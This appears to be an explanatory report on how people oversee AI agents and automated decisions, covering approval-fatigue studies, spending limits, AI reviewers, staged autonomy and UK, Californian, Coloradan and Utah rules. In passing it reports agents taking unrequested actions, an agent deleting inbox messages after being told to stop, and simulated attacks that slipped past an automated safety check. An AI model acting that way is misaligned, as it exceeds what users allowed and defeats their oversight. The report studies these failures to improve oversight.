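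Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that tested whether people notice danger. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

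The testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own code was at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prefer the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. Still, real users approve 97% of these requests, and half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval.

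*Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, found that 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed an agent's changes step by step. People tended to supervise the agent less closely as they grew more confident in it. One interviewee said that following the agent's reasoning too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. They restricted the agent before it started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They found it hard to review code they had not written, so they used shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

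That shortcut can miss errors that cause no visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily found the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects because they ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem or misread the evidence when they saw it, yet they remained highly confident. A refund to the wrong person is also a silent defect, because the payment system reports success.

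People do better in some settings. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, another left this to an AI reviewer, and the third set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Yan's figures imply the following results:

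| How the decision was made | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| A person approved each action | About 60% |
| An AI model reviewed each action | About 54% |
| The user's standing rules | About 40% |

The first figure is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. Yan's participants judged only 18 actions, described in everyday language, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding job as technical commands kept appearing. A company that wants real approval should probably copy Yan's study by making few requests and explaining plainly what each will do.

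Participants could set each standing rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules failed because participants still had to decide during the day, and they then approved most of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, 133 had a person's approval. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

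In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely the person took part. Agents took fewer problematic actions when they and their supervisors worked from a plan, but the plan did not help people as much in stopping such an action once it was visible. Part of the difficulty may be keeping up with what is on the screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a 2025 study of agents that operate websites, eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions because the page changed quickly.

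Human involvement can still improve results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a 2026 paper on how people find agents' errors, cites several systems in which people and agents working together outperformed fully autonomous ones. In those systems, people contribute knowledge and corrections rather than just clicking "approve".

### Does overseeing an agent wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that human oversight of agents weakens over time. An agent's user has a job to finish and must also judge each of the agent's requests, follow a long plan and foresee side effects. The agent produces more text than anyone can read, so users begin to approve requests without reading them. As the agent takes over the work, users also lose practice in the skills they need to recognise its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne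 Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the better an automated system works, the less prepared its operator is to take over.

Human approval of agents' actions could create a feedback loop. Developers may use approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training on their approvals would reward agents for sounding confident, which would make the next mistake harder to see.

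Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that people rarely study explanations closely, and that no interface can fix a workplace that rewards fast approval. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated the progress this would require, and that current rules require oversight anyway.

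The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is strong evidence that attention fades within a session. The evidence that months of overseeing agents erode a person's skills is weak. Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on studies of other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts and early research on people writing essays with AI. Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupt agents more often, which suggests that some people learn to supervise them better.

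Their remedies are sensible even if the long-term effect is small. Organisations could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. They could also plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a rest or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge staff for other purposes.

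### Limits on money and volume

An organisation can restrict what an agent can do instead of having someone approve every action. Suppose a refund agent normally pays out €48,000 an hour, and the company sets limits of €100 per refund and €60,000 per hour. If a fault makes the agent pay every customer twice, it will spend €96,000 an hour and reach the hourly limit after about 37 minutes. Without the hourly limit, a fault that started at midnight would cost an extra €384,000 by 8 a.m.

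If the fault instead sends ordinary amounts to the wrong people, hourly spending stays at €48,000 and the limit doesn't stop the payments. The best practical evidence for such limits comes from share trading, where brokers have had to use them for years.

A limit on an agent's actions has to be in software that the agent cannot override. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her inbox, even after she told it to stop. The model treats an instruction in a prompt as more text and may not follow it, but a payment system that rejects any refund above €100 enforces that limit whatever the model produces.

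*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing such limits into a "behavioral envelope", a specification of which tools and data each agent may use and when a person must review its work. Separate software checks every action against the envelope. The paper's prototype shows that the design can run, but not that it prevents losses in a working business.

### Delayed and reversible actions

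*Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a 2026 framework for agents that operate computers, recommends that agents prefer actions people can undo. For example, an agent can draft an email instead of sending it, move a file to a recycle bin instead of erasing it, or do a dry run that lists what a command would do without running it. The framework reserves previews and explicit approval for high-impact actions, such as transferring money.

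This approach is attractive if irreversible actions are as rare as in Anthropic's sample. A company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day would have to review about 800 of them beforehand. But Claude judged each action separately, and reversibility can depend on circumstances. Deleting a storage volume is reversible if the backups are stored elsewhere, but PocketOS's backups were on the same volume.

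PocketOS is also the clearest practical case for delay, although it is a single incident. The company noticed its loss at once, so a 48-hour delay would have been more than long enough. If nobody checks during the delay, the same mistake just happens later. Delaying refunds also makes honest customers wait two extra days for their money, though a company could pay small refunds immediately and hold large or unusual ones. A delay can't recall private information once an agent has sent it to the wrong person.

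### Reviewing plans and batches

People seem to take a plan more seriously than a single command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests. This doesn't prove that they scrutinize plans more closely, since a plan may just give them more to disagree about. *Waypoint*, a 2026 paper on planning with coding agents, reports that engineers using another system approved 82% of its plans. It also warns that reading a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust. Readers can't tell from a list of steps which ones rest on a guess.

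*Babysitting AI Agents*, a 2026 study of users' complaints about agents, suggests that people should supervise the terms of the job instead of each action. A manager would state what the agent may do and how, change those terms while it works, and receive evidence such as screenshots afterwards. The proposal addresses users' complaints, but researchers still need to test whether people catch more errors this way.

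Mitchell and colleagues favour letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews all of it. The reviewer can then spot patterns such as ten refunds to the same bank account, which would look ordinary one at a time. The company should hold the payments until the review is over, or the money will be gone before the reviewer finds the pattern. But reviewing in batches can also make careless approval easier, as it did at Cigna, where a doctor could deny 50 claims in ten seconds.

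The right size for a batch of steps depends on the consequences of finding an error late. Checking after every step wastes time, but checking only at the end may mean redoing everything that followed an early error. *When Should Users Check?*, a 2026 paper on multi-step tasks, calculates checkpoints that minimise the total time spent confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing. In its test, 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Compared with checking at the end, the calculated checkpoints cut the time per task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The method assumes that people can redo the work, so it suits drafting a report better than making a series of payments.

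### A second AI as reviewer

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. People refused only six of the dangerous commands it allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone.

Anthropic now uses this check by default for many customers. It lets safe actions proceed and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

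Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the check with artificial attacks. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work.

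In Yan's results, the AI reviewer blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions than people did, which is a reason for caution. A command to erase a database looks dangerous to any reviewer that knows the language, but an unrequested purchase is wrong only because of what the user wanted. A refund to the wrong customer is more like the purchase. An AI reviewer may also share the agent's mistakes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

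### Extending autonomy in stages

A company can start by having a person approve each refund, let the agent pay small ones alone once it has a good record, and raise the limit later. Many users already do something like this intuitively. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues about thinking, after seeing good work, "I can offload this. Let it do it."

A statistical standard is stricter. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1%, that chance drops below 5% at 299 cases, so about 300 refunds without an error support the claim that the agent is wrong less than 1% of the time. Supporting a claim of less than 0.1% takes about 3,000 refunds without an error. At €4 a review, those trials would cost roughly €1,200 and €12,000.

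The calculation assumes that reviewers find every error. If they find half, 300 apparently clean cases support only a claim that the error rate is below 2%. If they notice as few errors as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, that limit rises to about 7%. A company that has not measured what share of errors its reviewers find could therefore promote an unreliable agent because they missed its mistakes.

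A good record also applies only to similar work. A company learns little about how an agent would handle a €5,000 dispute from 300 correct refunds of €20, and it has to gather new evidence whenever it changes the model or rewrites the prompt. Deng's audit method, described earlier, accounts for some of this, but Deng tested it on single payment decisions, which are far simpler than an agent's 20 steps.

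## 2025 to 2027: new rules in the United Kingdom and the American states

Since 2025, several legislatures have moved away from the EU's rules on how far software may act alone. Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but since 5 February 2026 it has let organisations automate most serious decisions as long as people can challenge the result. The American states have no common approach. California has separate rules for businesses in general, for dismissals and for health insurers. Colorado rewrote its AI law before the first version took effect, and Utah is letting an AI system prescribe acne medicine.

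### Britain now permits most automated decisions

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The change does not apply to decisions made before February 2026.

Article 22A covers much the same decisions as before. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act does not specify how much weight to give this. Presumably an employer that mostly follows a computer's profile of a worker needs better evidence that a manager made up their own mind.

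The main change is that an organisation no longer needs a contract, a law or the person's consent before it automates a significant decision. It still needs an ordinary legal ground for using personal data, but its own "legitimate interests" will often be enough. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership had proposed much the same arrangement for the EU in 2017. The Act does not let organisations rely on one new ground, "recognised legitimate interests", for these decisions. That ground covers purposes such as preventing crime and does not require the organisation to weigh its needs against the person's.

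Under Article 22C, the controller must have measures that:

- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations about it
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest it.

An employer with 60 job applications could therefore let software reject most of them without showing that it was impractical for a recruiter to read them. Uber could have let software suspend drivers without a human reviewing the decision first, though it would still have had to inform them.

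The new rule is better for companies that make many small decisions quickly, and it removes one reason to pretend that a person is deciding. Under the old rule, admitting that a decision was automated could make it unlawful. Now it usually means only that the company must provide the four safeguards. But three of the safeguards help only people who respond, and most people in Australia's 2015 Robodebt trial did not.

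### Sensitive data, the police and the intelligence services

Stricter conditions still apply to significant decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Software may make such a decision alone only in two situations. In the first, the person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the personal data behind the decision, so a lender with consent to use medical records could not add a purchased file that the applicant knew nothing about. In the second, the processing serves a substantial public interest, and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

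A life insurer that scores people's medical histories must therefore meet one of these conditions, while a lender that scored applicants as Svea Ekonomi did would probably need only the four safeguards.

The police have separate rules, which apply only to decisions with adverse effects. The police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Someone wrongly picked out by software might therefore get a human review without ever knowing about it.

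The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. This apparently holds even if the person never uses that opportunity.

### Who defines meaningful involvement in Britain

On 31 March 2026, the ICO opened a consultation on its new guidance. The draft contains the test described earlier, under which spot checks do not count as meaningful involvement.

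Ministers can overrule that view under Article 22D, which lets them make regulations specifying when human involvement counts as meaningful and which effects count as significant, if both Houses of Parliament approve. For example, they could declare that a five-second review is insufficient, or that checking one case in twenty is enough for the whole batch. Critics of the bill objected to giving ministers power over such central definitions. Ministers may add to the four safeguards but cannot use these regulations to amend Article 22C. *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, advises organisations to watch for such regulations and document their human reviews.

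The ICO has paid particular attention to recruitment. In November 2024 it reported on audits of companies that supply AI hiring tools and made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names. An employer that used a candidate's guessed ethnicity to reject them automatically would probably be using sensitive data, and so could not rely on the new permissive rule. The duty to give information should also help rejected applicants.

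In a September 2026 report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused", with many regulators but no body to coordinate them. Its examples of harm include software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee asked for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also objected that large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find or prevent a fault. The government had until mid-November to respond.

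The committee identified a gap in Articles 22A to 22D with its point about developers. The articles give a rejected applicant a claim against the employer. If one supplier's tool wrongly rejects the same people at 50 employers, each applicant has to challenge each employer separately, but a regulator that examined the tool could deal with the fault once.

### California's privacy rules

California's rules on automated decisions apply when a business uses technology in place of a person to make decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. The California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator, announced the rules' approval in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025).

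The rules cover technology that uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025). To "substantially replace" human decision-making means to use the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, to count as involved, a human must know how to interpret the output, analyse it and weigh it with other information, and have authority to make or change the decision.

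This test closely resembles the ICO's, but passing it has a greater effect, because a business that passes is exempt from all the rules on automated decisions, including the duties to give notice and to explain how it used the technology. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the agency removed those words after businesses objected.

The California rules would probably not apply to the recruiter who followed 99% of a model's recommendations to reject if that recruiter opened each application and weighed it with the model's output. In Europe, an applicant could still argue from the SCHUFA ruling that the recommendation was itself the decision. The California test depends on what the reviewer did, so it is easier for a business to apply than SCHUFA's "draws strongly" test, but a reviewer can meet it and still defer to the model.

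Where the rules apply, people can learn how the business used the technology and can opt out of it. On paper, a right to opt out before a decision is made goes further than the EU or British safeguards. But a business can generally offer an appeal to a qualified human reviewer instead. For hiring and for allocating work or pay, it can also refuse opt-outs if its system works for the intended purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Many loans fall outside the rules because California's privacy law exempts data covered by a federal law on financial privacy.

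### California's law on dismissal

SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, applies even when a manager takes part in the decision. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. In October 2025 he had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, which would have required employers to tell workers about automated decision systems in advance. He complained of "unfocused notification requirements". The law firm Crowell & Moring points out that the new law requires notice only afterwards.

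The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) deals with two levels of reliance:

- An employer may not rely **solely** on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
- An employer that relies **primarily** on a system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If the person cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

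The law defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". "Solely" presumably means that the decision was based only on the system's output, but "primarily" is harder to interpret. Suppose a warehouse system flags a worker as slow, and a manager reads the personnel file for five minutes before dismissing the worker. The manager might honestly believe that the file mattered more, but would not have opened it without the flag. A court could reasonably ask either which evidence weighed most or whether the dismissal would have happened without the system, and the two tests can lead to different conclusions.

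The rule on evidence makes this ambiguity less useful to employers. Once someone has proved that a system was used, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. This is much fairer than expecting a worker to reconstruct what happened in the employer's office, the difficulty the Amsterdam drivers faced. The drafting is careless, though. The clause applies to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision" but leaves out termination there, so an employer might argue that the burden doesn't shift when it fires someone. A court would probably reject that argument, because the same sentence mentions termination later.

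The weakest part is the rule on what the human has to check. The law lets the reviewer corroborate the output with interviews, personnel files or the employee's work, but also with the data the system used. Suppose a system flags 100 workers for dismissal, and a faulty scanner has recorded long idle periods for 20 of them. A reviewer who compares the flags with the scanner log will confirm all 100, because the log contains the errors. Asking the supervisors might identify most of the 20, but the law would apparently accept either check.

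SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post critical of the law, compares it with a dispute at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore, where about 300 full-time workers lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year. A lawyer for Amazon wrote in 2018 that its system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon said that supervisors could override it. Under SB 947, if the company relied primarily on the system, somebody would have to corroborate each dismissal, so the option to override would not be enough. That is an improvement, but a modest one if the person checks only the productivity figures.

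The employee receives a separate written notice with the decision. It must disclose that the employer relied on the system, confirm that a person corroborated the output, and name someone to contact. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. The description could reveal a wrong absence record, but not necessarily the cut-off or how much each fact counted, so it gives employees less than the EU's right to an explanation.

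Successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed workers' right to sue for damages, replaced "worker" with "employee" and took "deactivation" out of most of the text. The law therefore probably does not protect drivers whom a platform treats as independent contractors, although the largest European case arose from drivers' deactivations. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If each unlawful dismissal counts as one violation, dismissing 100 people costs $50,000. The Commissioner and prosecutors can also seek punitive damages in a civil action, which would worry a large employer more.

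### Colorado and the federal government

Colorado's new law covers more decisions made by people. It applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A ranking system could still meet a test like this even if a recruiter carefully reviewed its rankings, because they may have influenced the recruiter's choice.

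Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and postponed it until 30 June 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, so the original never took effect. The new law starts on 1 January 2027. Companies must notify people before a consequential decision and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists human review and recordkeeping among the new law's other main elements.

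Colorado dropped the duties most likely to catch a fault before it affected many people. The 2024 Act would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess their systems every year. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the replacement omits both requirements. An applicant can learn from an explanation why a lender refused them, but not that the lender refused 500 similar people for the same bad reason. The attorney general could look for that pattern in the records and can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

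The replacement also voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of automated decisions (Holland & Knight, 2026). This addresses part of the British committee's complaint about liability, since a supplier could not use such a clause to make its customers pay for its own discrimination.

According to Holland & Knight, the rewrite followed months of legal and political pressure, including opposition from the federal government. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of litigation can encourage a state to weaken one. Elon Musk's company xAI also sued over Colorado's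 law. When Polis signed the replacement, Davis Wright Tremaine warned that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new law's start.

Companies fairly complain that the rules differ between states. A national employer may need one procedure for Colorado and another for California, and the same recruiter's review may satisfy one state's law but not the other's. A single federal standard would solve that problem if it set real duties. Blocking state laws without replacing them would leave people to rely on older discrimination, credit and employment laws, which seldom require an employer to disclose that it used an automated system.

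### Laws on insurance denials

Some states have avoided the question of whether a person or the software really made a decision by allowing only a professional to deny care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent health professional must make that judgement after considering the patient's clinical history and circumstances. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, and Texas forbids automated systems to make adverse determinations even in part.

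The California law still lets software approve care. This makes sense because a wrong denial may leave a sick person without treatment, while a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money. The European Commission suggested a similar arrangement for loans in 1992.

Signatures like those at Cigna should not satisfy California's law, because nobody can consider a clinical history in 1.2 seconds. Proving a violation would still require the insurer's internal records. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to the health plans that large employers fund themselves. Federal law governs those plans, which cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs.

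### How the rules compare

| Law | When it applies | Is automation allowed by default? | What a person must do | What the affected person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | No; needs a contract, law or consent | Usually review on request | Explanation, human review, chance to respond and contest |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Same | Yes, except with sensitive data | Review on request | Information, human review, chance to respond and contest |
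| California privacy rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces a person in a significant decision | Yes | Hear an appeal, if the business offers this instead of an opt-out | Information, and an opt-out or appeal, with exceptions |
| California SB 947 | Employer relies solely or primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss | No, if solely automated | Corroborate the output before the employer uses it | Notice afterwards and a description of their own data |
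| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology materially influences a consequential decision | Yes | Human review | Notice, an explanation of an adverse outcome, and review |
| California SB 1120 | Health insurer judges medical necessity | Approvals yes, denials no | A qualified professional decides | Appeal under other health insurance law |

A company could follow every rule in the table without measuring how many errors its reviewers catch. The laws differ on when a person must take part, but none of them sets the number of correct decisions a system must make before it may act without human review. Utah has set such numbers for two medical services.

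### Utah's first 100 prescriptions

In October 2026 Nolla Health launched a pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The app photographs the patient's face, asks for a medical history and calculates a severity score (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, for mild to moderate acne, and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

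A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before it goes out. The system issues the next 400 without prior approval, and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

How much confidence do those numbers justify? Rearranging the earlier formula for a refund agent's trial gives the highest error rate that n cases without an error cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

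**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n**

The result depends on how many errors the physicians notice:

| Cases reviewed with no error found | Highest plausible error rate, if reviewers miss nothing | If reviewers notice half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Even if the first stage has no errors, the true rate of wrong prescriptions could therefore plausibly be as high as about 3%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription before a physician reviewed their case. A single error among the first 100 would raise the highest plausible rate to about 4.7%, so a count of cases means little unless the state also sets how many errors it will tolerate.

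These limits seem reasonable for a skin cream. A patient can usually stop using it if it causes irritation, and a physician who finds a mistake a few days later can still correct it. The same 100 cases would be far too few for a drug that could kill someone. If the app overlooks an important allergy in one patient in 1,000, even the first 500 cases have only about a 39% chance of including such a mistake.

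The physicians may also miss errors because they review much the same evidence the app used. If a photograph doesn't show a rash or a patient leaves out a medicine, the physician will probably agree with a prescription that an in-person examination would have prevented. Having physicians choose a treatment before seeing the app's choice would reduce automation bias but would not give them the missing information.

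Utah's earlier pilot, with a company called Doctronic, requires more initial checks for a simpler task, renewing prescriptions that a doctor has already issued. Physicians must verify the AI's first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then review a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the same rate held without prior review, physicians would have disagreed with about 90 of every 1,000 renewals issued. The sample was small, the physicians worked with Doctronic, and a disagreement doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, because two doctors can differ.

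In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). By October, the state had added the acne service and two other pilots (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

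Weekly sampling can detect a common fault fairly soon if the sample is large enough. Suppose the acne app issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, 1% of them are wrong, and physicians check a random 10%, as in the Doctronic pilot. They then have a 63% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks. After three weeks, about 30 patients will have received a wrong prescription, and the physicians will have checked about three of those prescriptions.

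Those patients keep their legal remedies. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla a 12-month waiver of specified rules, but forbids it to imply that the state endorses its product or to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. Nolla therefore has a financial reason to check more prescriptions than the pilot requires, at least to catch mistakes serious enough that a patient might sue.
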